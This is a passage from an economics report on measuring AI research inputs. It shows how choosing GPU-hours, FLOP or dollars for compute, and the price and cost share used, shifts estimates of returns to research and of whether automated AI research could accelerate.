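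Stock makes it harder to tell which date's price a researcher's pay reflects. Under US accounting rules, a company generally values a stock grant on the day it makes the grant and spreads that amount over the years the employee must stay. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million of stock over four years and its valuation then triples. Its accounts still show $1 million a year, but the shares the researcher receives each year are now worth $3 million, and an equally good new recruit may ask for that much. At the September rent, the recorded cost would rent 35 H100s, and the new recruit's stock would rent 104. The recorded cost, like an old compute contract, reflects what the lab has already agreed to pay, but the choice between another researcher and more chips depends on the current price.

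Many private companies also make employees' stock awards conditional on a public listing. They record no expense for these awards until the listing, then record much of it at once, so a lab's payroll can jump in a quarter when it hires nobody.

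## How much does the unit change measured growth?

Suppose a lab doubles its GPU-hours in a year. Some of the added chips are newer models, so the average GPU-hour supplies 1.5 times as many FLOP. Rent per GPU-hour rises 20%, research headcount grows 1.6-fold, and compute averages 60% of research spending.

The lab's compute has grown 2-fold in GPU-hours, 3-fold in FLOP (2 × 1.5) and 2.4-fold in undeflated dollars (2 × 1.2). With compute in GPU-hours, the cost-share formula gives

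g_R = 0.4 × ln 1.6 + 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.19 + 0.42 = 0.60,

so research input grew 1.83-fold. If software efficiency tripled in the same year, g_A is ln 3, or 1.10, and the returns to research are r = 1.10 / 0.60 = 1.82.

| Unit for compute | Growth in compute | Growth in research input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.00-fold | 1.83-fold | 1.82 |
| Undeflated dollars | 2.40-fold | 2.04-fold | 1.54 |
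| FLOP | 3.00-fold | 2.33-fold | 1.30 |

All three rows describe the same people, chips and discoveries. Yet an r of 1.82 implies that doubling research input multiplies software efficiency by 3.5, while an r of 1.30 implies a factor of only 2.5.

The value of r measured in undeflated dollars depends on how rent changes. Here it is the middle of the three values because rent rose by less than the chips improved. If rent had fallen 20%, spending would have grown only 1.6-fold and r would have been 2.34, the highest of the three. If rent had doubled, spending would have quadrupled and r would have been 1.08, the lowest.

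Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives compute less weight, modeling software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With this formula, the invented lab's r is 1.93 when compute is measured in GPU-hours and 1.46 when it is measured in FLOP, a somewhat smaller difference.

Tadepalli uses the formula to divide the credit for faster progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion, and that accounting for this expansion brings AI's share of the credit below half. AI's share also depends on the unit of compute. For the invented lab, the growth in compute alone would multiply progress by 1.37 if compute is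 measured in GPU-hours and by 1.64 if it is measured in FLOP, so less of any observed acceleration would be attributed to AI when the unit is FLOP.

### OpenAI's spending and the missing price

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made an estimate of this kind from real data in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their first approach measured research input by the number of published papers, and gave central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their second approach combined OpenAI's labor and compute for the period after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

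| Quantity | Value | Yearly growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_E, experiment compute | 1.3 | 3.7-fold | OpenAI's annual compute spending |
| g_L, labor | 0.85 | 2.3-fold | OpenAI's staff counts |
| g_A, software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0-fold | Falling compute needs for training language models |
| S_E, compute's cost share | 0.67 | | OpenAI's research budget |

The growth rates are in logarithms, or log points, so 1.3 means multiplication by e^1.3. Putting the values into the formula gives

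r = 1.1 / (0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96.

This is just below 1, where better software would no longer be enough to keep progress from slowing.

The model calls for a quantity of compute, but the 1.3 comes from spending. Ho and Whitfill's appendix mentions no adjustment for prices, so they most likely used the growth in dollars as it stood. If g_p is the growth rate of the price of compute, correcting for it changes the estimate to

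r = 1.1 / (1.15 − 0.67 g_p).

The next table shows the results of applying this formula to several price changes. Ho and Whitfill did not publish these recalculations. The two H100 rows use SemiAnalysis' rental prices from late 2023 to October 2025, converted to yearly rates.

| Assumed yearly change in the price of compute | Reason for considering it | Recalculated r |
|---|---|---|
| −35% | Composite rental price of an H100 | 0.77 |
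| −33% | Epoch AI's 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar | 0.78 |
| −30% | Round figure for a falling price per FLOP | 0.79 |
| −24% | One-year contract price of an H100 | 0.82 |
| 0% | Spending used without a deflator | 0.96 |
| +8% | Increase needed for r to equal 1 | 1.00 |
| +20% | A year of scarce chips | 1.07 |

All the falling price series give results between 0.77 and 0.82, so whether to deflate matters more than which of these series is used. The rows with rising prices cannot apply to the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, but they could apply to 2026, in which case the same method without a deflator would give an r that is too low.

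Growth in physical computing power provides a rough check on the correction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Using that growth rate in place of spending growth gives a recalculated r of 0.90. The same rate implies that the price OpenAI paid for computing fell only about 10% a year, much less than the rental series suggest. Long contracts could explain some of this difference, since a lab with a fixed price does not benefit when market prices fall. The periods also differ, and the estimate of computing power covers all of OpenAI's computing. Still, an r between 0.8 and 0.9 seems more likely than 0.96, given the other numbers Ho and Whitfill chose.

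Changing the period of the spending data can matter as much as deflating it. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grew threefold a year, while Ho and Whitfill used 3.7-fold. With threefold growth and their other values, r is 1.08 without a deflator and 0.88 if prices fall 30% a year. Compute's cost share has less influence. Across the range Ho and Whitfill considered, from 0.59 to 0.75, the undeflated r only moves from 0.99 to 0.93.

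### Other errors of the same size

Measuring only one lab's inputs pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI also draws on outside work, especially from universities. They expect academic labor and compute to have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower g_R and raise r.

With prices falling 30% a year, OpenAI's own research input grew about fourfold a year. For r to return to 1, total input, including that of researchers outside the company, would need to have grown only threefold a year. That is possible if outside work matters a great deal, but Ho and Whitfill note that nobody has good data on how much compute academic researchers used over time. The errors from omitting the deflator and omitting outside researchers could cancel, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

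Uncertainty about software efficiency is larger than either. Cunningham and colleagues collect several published estimates of its growth. Some cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Others cover all of training. The table combines these estimates with Ho and Whitfill's inputs. Its values of r are recalculations and do not appear in either work.

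| Growth of software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r with undeflated spending | r if prices fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scales | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3.5-fold | Entire process | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 10-fold | Entire process | 2.00 | 1.66 |

If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the choice to deflate determines whether the estimate of r is above or below 1. At tenfold growth, r is well above 1 either way. Measuring the true growth of software efficiency therefore deserves more effort than measuring the price of compute, although the price is probably easier to determine, since a lab knows what it pays.

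The choice of unit doesn't change the answer if experiment compute stays fixed and the index is Cobb-Douglas. Acceleration then requires (1 − 0.67)r to exceed 1, so r must be above 3. Ho and Whitfill make this adjustment and find that all their estimates of r fall below the threshold. Even the 2.00 in the table is too low. Given their figures for labor and software efficiency, r would reach 3 only if compute had grown by just 14% or so a year, and every serious measure of OpenAI's compute grew much faster. The unit can determine whether growth accelerates if AI labor substitutes easily for experiments, because r then only has to exceed 1.

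### A calibration from the world's chips

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of experiment compute from a physical measure, the world's AI chip capacity, rather than from one lab's spending. They round this growth to a tripling each year. They assume that software efficiency also triples each year, as does labor, based on estimates of staff at leading labs. All three growth rates are then ln 3, and r = 1.

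Labor and compute both grow at a rate of ln 3 in this calibration, so their weighted average is ln 3 whatever the cost shares are. This is convenient because Cunningham and colleagues do not know the shares. If the two growth rates differed, the shares would affect the average.

The rounding makes little difference. The underlying growth estimates are 3.3-fold for chips and two- to threefold for staff, so the calibration uses a slightly low value for compute and the top of the range for labor. If compute makes up two-thirds of spending, growth of 3.3-fold in compute and 2.5-fold in labor still gives an r of almost exactly 1.

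The calibration also leaves out the compute that runs AI research agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues accept that research input is probably growing much faster now as a result. They keep ln 3 because these agents likely still make up a small part of spending, and because the estimate of software efficiency dates from 2024.

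A small share of research spending can still affect measured growth if it grows this fast. Suppose agents accounted for an average of 3% of research spending over six months in which their compute grew 100-fold. They would add 0.03 × ln 100 = 0.14 to the log growth of research input. If everything else tripled each year, it would contribute 0.55 over the same six months, so agents would increase measured growth by about a quarter.

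Measuring the use of agents also requires choosing a unit. Epoch AI values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay, and finds that it has recently doubled about every month, which would be 64-fold growth in six months. This figure and OpenAI's 100-fold figure differ in scope, period and unit, so they do not contradict each other. Customer prices include a profit margin and can change even when the amount of computing does not.

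### What the threshold of 0.15 means

Cunningham and colleagues use r to ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition is

r × (growth in research input per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1.

The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. An increase of about 1% in training compute (0.01 log points) goes with an increase of 0.065 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. With r = 1, the condition holds if one more ECI point raises research input by more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

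This number comes from following the loop once. Suppose a lab starts using a model that scores one ECI point higher than the last, and its research input rises by 0.15 log points. Since r is 1, software efficiency eventually rises by the same amount. Multiplying by 6.5 gives one more ECI point, so the next model is again one point better. If research input had risen by more than 0.15, each improvement would have been larger than the last, and if it had risen by less, the improvements would have shrunk until the lab added people or chips.

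Epoch AI reports ECI scores of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. With r = 1, switching from Sol to Astra would have to raise OpenAI's research input by 85% to meet the condition.

The required increase depends on r, and r depends on how fast compute grew. The next table varies only the growth rate of compute. Labor and software efficiency still triple each year, and compute is assumed to make up two-thirds of spending. Except in the row for threefold growth, the values of r and the thresholds are recalculated here and do not come from Cunningham and colleagues.

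| Measure of compute | Yearly growth | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic capacity of chips sold each quarter, worldwide | 2.5-fold | 1.12 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic capacity of all chips, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' value | 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's power capacity, 2024–2025 | 3.1-fold | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Arithmetic capacity of all chips since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 0.95 | 0.16 |
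| Anthropic's compute spending, undeflated | 4-fold | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Capacity of all chips to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 0.79 | 0.19 |

For OpenAI's switch to GPT-6 Astra, the required increase in research input would be 73% if compute grew 2.5-fold a year and 106% if it grew fourfold. The rows with 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold growth use Li's two measures of what is apparently the same stock of chips. r is above 1 when the chips are measured by how much arithmetic they can do, and well below 1 when they are measured by their ability to run agents.

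Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's models to make a rough estimate of how far AI research is from the threshold. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8 has an ECI score 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that gains on individual tasks overstate gains in research as a whole.

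The estimate of 0.09 is below every threshold in the table, so no measure in the table changes the conclusion. The threshold would fall to 0.09 if compute had grown only about 1.5-fold a year. A different estimate of software efficiency could change the conclusion. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the original inputs, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would be 0.07. The estimate of 0.09 would then be high enough, but a twofold productivity gain, at 0.04 per point, would not.

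Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the gain from the latest point.

### From the world's chips to one lab's experiments

The measures in the table are sometimes used as stand-ins for one another, but several steps separate the world's chips from a lab's experiments. In growth rates,

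growth of a lab's experiment FLOP = growth of world capacity + growth of the lab's share of it + growth of the experiments' share of the lab's compute + growth of utilization.

Here utilization also includes the share of time the chips are busy. World capacity is a good substitute only if the other three terms are small or cancel out.

Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to developing or running the leading labs' models, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of compute have been rising. Growth in much of the world total is therefore weak evidence about frontier research. The 2.5-fold figure from You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* also covers only new chips, while a lab runs its experiments on all the chips it has. Growth in these quarterly additions may have slowed somewhat since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically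 significant and notes that it could be a lull between chip generations.

Even a figure for the right lab may need converting to another unit. OpenAI disclosed its capacity as electric power, which grew more slowly than its computing power. Under the table's assumptions, measuring compute in gigawatts would give an r of 0.98, while measuring it in H100-equivalents, which grew about fourfold a year, would give 0.85.

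Spending figures are specific to a lab, but they depend on prices as well as the amount of compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense grew 4.3-fold, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, according to Sacra. But the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion for short-term capacity, and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that this capacity cost considerably more than similar capacity under multi-year agreements.

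Neither account gives the size of the difference. Suppose the short-term capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity, roughly the gap between some of the short and long contracts that cloud companies signed in 2026. The $5 billion would then have bought what $2.5 billion buys on a long contract. If the other quarters included no such premium, Anthropic's compute, measured at long-contract prices, grew 3.7-fold. If labor, software efficiency and the cost share stay as in the table, this change raises the recalculated r from 0.82 to 0.88. This adjustment corrects only for the mix of contracts, so a general rise or fall in long-contract prices would need a separate correction.

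Anthropic's total also includes compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending by Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai separates R&D compute from other compute, but even the R&D part includes final training runs.

This last step can change the answer as much as any price. If a lab's total compute grows fourfold in a year while a popular product reduces the share used for experiments from 50% to 35%, its experiment compute grows only 2.8-fold. Under the table's other assumptions, r is 0.85 using total compute and 1.04 using experiment compute. For a lab that moved chips from customers to research, using total compute would overstate r instead. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, but calculating a growth rate requires at least two snapshots with the same categories.

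## How does the price used change the weight on compute?

This report has so far taken compute's weight in the research input index as given, usually at 60% or two-thirds. The weight comes from compute's share of research costs. That share is the same whatever physical unit is used to measure compute, but it depends on the price the analyst uses and on which expenses count as research spending.

### OpenAI's bills in 2024

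Ho and Whitfill based their cost share on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute's share is then 1 / 1.7, or 59%. A fuller calculation, which counted only research staff, added equity and covered a broader set of research costs, gave about 75%. They used the average of the two, 67%.

The $1 billion was probably only part of the cost of the year's research compute. According to the press reports Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI amortized this cost over "multiple years", so it recorded part of it in 2024 and left the rest for later. The length of the schedule is not public. If it was four years, spreading the cost of the same research over six years instead would have reduced the recorded amount to $667 million and compute's share to 49%.

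Spreading the cost makes sense for a chip that will still be working in three years' time. But OpenAI rented its compute in 2024, and a rented hour is gone once the experiment has run. An analyst measuring research input for 2024 needs the full cost of the hours used that year. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which puts the cost at $2 billion and compute's share at 74%. With a four-year schedule the cost would be $4 billion and the share 85%. (This arithmetic ignores costs carried over from earlier years, which would make the true 2024 bill smaller.)

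OpenAI also reported $3 billion for training compute. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it combines the two into about $5 billion of R&D compute. It attributes roughly $500 million of that to final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion is the broadest measure of experiment compute.

| What counts as compute | Compute bill | Share, against $700 million of salaries |
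|---|---|---|
| Reported research compute, on a six-year schedule instead of four | $0.67 billion | 49% |
| Reported research compute | $1.0 billion | 59% |
| Research compute with a two-year amortization undone | $2.0 billion | 74% |
| All R&D compute except final training runs | $4.5 billion | 87% |

The 87% figure is surely too high, because it compares a broad measure of compute with a narrow measure of labor that excludes stock compensation. OpenAI's total R&D spending, which was $7.81 billion in 2024 according to TechSpot, provides a check. Compute spending of $5 billion would be 64% of that total, or 62% if final training runs are excluded. The other $2.8 billion probably includes some data and equipment as well as people, so compute's share of spending on compute and labor alone should be somewhat higher.

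In 2025, OpenAI's R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. If all of the money paid to Microsoft was for compute, compute made up at least 55% of R&D spending, since OpenAI may also have rented research compute elsewhere.

### The price of an hour

Multiplying the price of compute by k multiplies the ratio of the compute bill to the labor bill by k. In 2024, Microsoft charged OpenAI around $10.30 an hour for a server with eight GPUs, according to *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*. Microsoft's public price was $13.64 on a three-year plan and $27.20 for pay-as-you-go customers. Suppose an analyst knew how many server-hours the $1 billion had bought at OpenAI's rate, but not the rate. Pricing those hours at the three-year rate would raise compute's share of the combined bill from 59% to 65%, and using the pay-as-you-go rate would raise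 it to 79%.

For a lab that owns its chips, using rental prices can have a similar effect. Cottier and colleagues got costs about twice as high with rental prices as with their depreciation method. If that ratio applied to a lab with a compute share of 59% at rental prices, its share at the owner's cost would be 42%.

Estimating the quantity of compute and multiplying it by a price can produce a much larger error. Whitfill and Wu inferred OpenAI's research compute from the training compute of its known models, which gave about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for 2023 and 2024. A critic pointed out that this much compute would cost around $30 million, but OpenAI is known to have spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The price was reasonable, but the quantity left out most of the experiments. Against the 2024 salary bill, $30 million would give compute a share of 4%.

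### Other companies' accounts

The stock-market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai avoid some of these problems. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. Compute was therefore 75% of the combined spending at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. Excluding final training runs, using Epoch AI's estimate of their proportion at each company, lowers these shares to about 70% and 69%. The staff figures cover all employees, so compute's share would be higher if only research staff were counted.

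Anthropic's staff costs are not available separately. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute, including final training runs, $2.7 billion on serving customers and $2.9 billion on everything else. Even if all of the $2.9 billion had gone to research staff, compute would have made up 59% of research spending.

Cottier and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, earlier estimated that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable central figure for the share of spending that labs devote to compute, and the evidence for it no longer comes only from one leaked budget.

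Regular disclosure would help, but companies would need to agree on what to include. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines a metric that measures R&D compute costs as a share of all R&D spending. By this definition, OpenAI's 2024 figure is the 64% calculated above. The metric is meant to track automation, since spending should shift from people to compute as AI systems take over research work. It therefore combines compute for AI research agents with compute for experiments, so a rising figure would not show that experiments had gained weight. The paper describes separating compute from labor as straightforward accounting, but OpenAI's figures suggest that companies will be harder to compare unless they also publish their amortization schedules.

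### An estimate from computer vision

Compute's cost share equals its weight only if labs minimize costs, so estimates that don't use spending are also useful. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) compares published computer vision systems to estimate how much of their improvement over earlier work was associated with more computation and how much with stronger research teams. Its pooled sample has 136 systems from 2012 to 2021, of which 96 classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and 40 detect objects in another collection, MS COCO.

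For each system, they measured progress over the baseline that other researchers were using at the time. The measure adds the logarithm of the proportional gain in accuracy to the logarithm of the proportional reduction in errors. A system that raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, would score ln(84/80) + ln(20/16) = 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. They then fitted

ln(progress) = b ln(computation) + h ln(human capital) + year effects + controls.

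The year effects account for what everyone in the field already knew. To measure human capital, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network predicted each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records. It had to compress everything it used about the authors into one number, which became the team's human capital measure. It predicted these outcomes far better than simple counts of earlier papers or citations did.

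A 1% increase in computation went with about 0.145% more progress (the estimate of b), and a 1% increase in human capital with about 0.278% more (the estimate of h). In a version with a time trend, the estimates were 0.176 and 0.298. A lab that minimized costs would spend b / (b + h) of its budget on compute, or 34% to 37%. This share is larger than b because b and h add up to less than 1. The implied share was 29% to 31% for image classification alone and 41% to 44% for object detection alone.

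Switching the unit for compute from FLOP to GPU-hours would hardly change these results if the research groups used similar chips at the time, because the regression compares systems from the same year. The unit for labor matters more. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. If a team with twice the measured human capital cost four times as much, the elasticity with respect to labor spending would be half of h, and compute's implied share would rise from 34% to 51%.

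The regression's compute measure also includes the compute used to train the published system, and leaves out failed attempts and preliminary tests. Some of the measured benefit of compute therefore comes from training a larger model, which can be more accurate without a better method, and this would make the estimated weight too high for experiment compute. An imperfect measure of human capital tends to push h toward zero, which also makes compute's estimated share too high. So the estimate is hard to reconcile with a weight of two-thirds, unless research at frontier labs depends on compute much more than academic computer vision did.

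### Asking how much research would slow down

Another option is to ask people who know AI research what would happen if a lab had less compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged from guesses and some poll questions that researchers with ten times less compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. In a Cobb-Douglas index this implies

weight on compute = log₁₀ 2.5 = 0.40.

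A threefold slowdown would imply 0.48. For the weight to be 0.67, research would have to slow 4.7-fold.

Some of the difference comes from how Greenblatt counts labor. The labor exponent, 0.6, applies after a discount for people working in parallel. Under this discount, doubling the staff helps only as much as making everyone 1.6 times as fast. That is roughly the 0.7 power of headcount, so the exponent on headcount is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Labs pay per person, so compute's share of cost should be compared with 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.42), or 0.49. This is closer to the accounts but still well below two-thirds.

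Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected to using spending data to learn about AI research. Kwa guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply it by only 1.18. These guesses imply that the elasticity of output to labor is about 2.5 times its elasticity to compute. If Anthropic minimized its costs, its labor bill would also be about 2.5 times its compute bill. Kwa put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and suspected that one of the economic assumptions was wrong.

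Whitfill replied that the best available data were OpenAI's $700 million and $1 billion, which give a ratio of 0.7. This reduces the discrepancy to about 3.5-fold. However, Ho and Whitfill's later, fuller calculation puts compute at 75%, which implies a ratio of 0.33 and brings the discrepancy back up to 7.5-fold.

Whitfill also accepted that costs may not rise in proportion to quantities. A lab that hires very fast has to pay for recruiting and training, and may have to raise everyone's salary to attract the next person. One more researcher then costs more than average pay. A bulk discount can make the next chip cheaper than the average chip. Cost minimization depends on the cost of the next unit, so both effects would make the usual cost share overstate compute's weight.

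Hiring costs alone could close even the 3.5-fold gap only if one more researcher cost Anthropic 3.5 times the average. If an additional chip also cost half the average, the researcher would need to cost only about 1.8 times the average, which is easier to believe. But in 2026, labs were adding short-term capacity at higher prices than they paid under their long contracts. At those prices an additional chip costs more than average, so the bias on the compute side reverses.

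Kwa's guesses could also be wrong, or labs could overrate compute. Cunningham and colleagues' proposed survey of research managers could help settle this. Its question about doubling both inputs would also test the Cobb-Douglas form, which predicts a gain of 1.5 × 1.18 = 1.77-fold with Kwa's numbers. A larger reported gain would suggest that compute and researchers are complements, and a smaller one would suggest that they are substitutes.

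### Why CES weights depend on the unit

In a Cobb-Douglas index, γ is compute's output elasticity, so an analyst can set it equal to compute's cost share. In a CES index, γ has no meaning until the analyst chooses units for compute and labor.

Suppose an analyst switches to a smaller unit for compute, so that every quantity becomes a times as large. The new number is E′ = aE. Since E = E′/a, the compute term in the CES formula becomes

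γE^ρ = γa^(−ρ) (E′)^ρ.

If a change of units multiplies the compute figure by a, the ratio of compute's weight to labor's weight must be multiplied by a^(−ρ) to describe the same research. Suppose ρ = −0.4, the weights are 0.5 each, and compute is measured in thousands of GPU-hours. If compute is restated in single GPU-hours, a is 1,000 and the ratio of the weights rises from 1 to 1,000^0.4, or about 16. Compute's weight becomes 16/17, or 0.94. In FLOP, compute's weight would differ from 1 by less than one part in a million. The lab's output elasticity and cost share do not change with the units. In the Cobb-Douglas case, ρ is zero and a^(−ρ) is 1, so the units do not affect the weights.

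This is easy to overlook. Besiroglu and colleagues write compute's cost share in the CES case as

S_E = bC^ρ / (bC^ρ + hH^ρ),

where C is compute and H is human capital. They conclude that if the two inputs are complements, the share must be below its Cobb-Douglas value, b / (b + h). That is true only when C is a larger number than H. They expect it to be, because compute grows faster than the number of scientists. But C could be 10^20 in FLOP and less than 1 as a fraction of the world's computing, and H has no natural unit to compare it with.

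The remedy is to measure both inputs relative to a base year. If E₀, L₀ and R₀ are the base-year values and S_E is compute's cost share in that year, the CES index becomes

R/R₀ = (S_E (E/E₀)^ρ + (1 − S_E)(L/L₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Both inputs are now unitless ratios that equal 1 in the base year, so counting compute in thousands or millions makes no difference. An accountant can also measure the weight.

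### How fast could research go with fixed compute?

The normalized index shows why the cost share matters to the debate about automated research. Suppose AI systems supply unlimited labor while experiment compute stays at its base-year level. If compute and labor are complements, ρ is negative and the labor term shrinks to zero as L grows. Research input then approaches a ceiling:

R/R₀ → S_E^(1/ρ).

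Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to estimate how much faster AI software could improve. With ρ = −0.4, based on an estimate for US manufacturing, the maximum pace is about six times today's. The paper sets compute's weight to 0.5 throughout and describes it as less important for this purpose than ρ. But because the paper also sets today's compute to 1, the weight equals compute's share of costs in the base year, and the data suggest that share is higher than 0.5.

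| Compute's base-year share | Where the share comes from | Ceiling if ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Computer vision regression, without a trend | 15 | 220 |
| 0.40 | Greenblatt's judgment | 9.9 | 98 |
| 0.50 | Forethought's assumption | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0.59 | OpenAI's salaries and reported research compute | 3.7 | 14 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's average | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | Ho and Whitfill's fuller calculation | 2.1 | 4.2 |

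Raising the weight on compute from Forethought's 0.5 to 0.67 cuts the ceiling on research input by half at ρ = −0.4 and by more than three-quarters at ρ = −0.2. The same ceiling applies to the pace of software progress only if doubling research input doubles that pace. If it raises the pace by less, the ceiling on progress is lower than the table shows.

The weight on compute also affects one of Forethought's arguments that compute is a weak bottleneck. Forethought considers a speed ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. A ceiling above 30 requires ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 if the weight is 0.5, and between about −0.12 and 0 if it is 0.67. At the higher weight, someone who trusts the intuition about maximum speed therefore has to believe that labor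 replaces compute more easily than Forethought assumed. If they instead trust the estimates of ρ from other industries, they should expect a lower ceiling.

Forethought also questions whether fixed compute means a fixed number of experiments, since more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If the number of experiments is the right measure of the input, the ceiling rises as software improves.

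Choosing a base year removes constant factors, such as the thousand in the example above, but it doesn't remove the differences between units that grow at different rates. Suppose a lab has a compute share of 67% and ρ is −0.4. Over the next year, its research staff grows 2.5-fold, its GPU-hours double and its FLOP quadruple. If compute is measured in FLOP, the formula predicts that compute's share will fall to 63%, and the ceiling measured from the new year is 3.2. If compute is measured in GPU-hours, the predicted share rises to 69%, and the ceiling is 2.5. The lab's accounts for the second year will show only one share, so at least one of these combinations of unit and ρ must be wrong.

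## Does the unit decide whether compute and labor are substitutes?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four AI labs. They found that compute and labor were strong substitutes when they measured compute in FLOP, but hardly substituted for each other when they measured it by the number of large experiments it could support. The choice of unit therefore determines whether a fixed stock of chips would eventually cap the research that AI systems could do.

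### Estimating σ from relative prices

For a lab that minimizes costs, the CES index implies that

((1−γ)/γ) × (E/L)^(1/σ) = w/p,

where the left side is what one more researcher adds to research input, divided by what one more unit of compute adds. Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ gives

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ)).

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line relating the log of compute per worker to the log of the wage divided by the price of compute. A slope of 2.58, for example, means that when the price of compute halves relative to the wage, labs use about six times as much compute per worker (2^2.58 ≈ 6).

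Whitfill and Wu fitted this line with a separate constant for each lab, which absorbs lasting differences between labs. They did not include a constant for each year. Most of the evidence about σ therefore comes from trends over time, and anything else that changed over those years can distort the estimate.

### Where the data come from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. These periods add up to 25 firm-years, but the main results list 27 observations, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. All dollar amounts are in 2023 prices.

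| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor (L) | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company | Includes staff who do no research |
| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up for each lab and year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a lab released no major model |
| Experiment compute (E) | One-third of training compute | Assumes one ratio for all labs and years |
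| Wage (w) | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Assumes that salary is 40% of total pay where accounts are missing |
| Price of compute (p) | Hourly rent at each lab's cloud provider, divided by the FLOP a chip can perform in an hour | Requires guessing which chips each lab used |

Because the quantity of compute is in FLOP, its price has to be per FLOP. To estimate that price, Whitfill and Wu assumed, for instance, that OpenAI used A100s in 2022 and H100s in 2024.

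They use rent even where a lab owns its chips, because in a competitive market the hourly rent should match the cost of owning a chip for that hour. A constant ratio between the two doesn't affect σ. If rent is always twice the owner's cost, ln(w/p) is too low by ln 2 in every year, and the lab's own constant absorbs the error. The estimate of σ could be biased if the ratio changed over time, but Cottier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the growth rates of the two costs in data that end in 2023. Assuming that the two move together would be much riskier in 2026, when short-term rents rose far above the cost of owning a chip.

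### The frontier experiment as a unit

To allow for experiments that have to grow along with the largest models, Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could fund:

N = xE/T.

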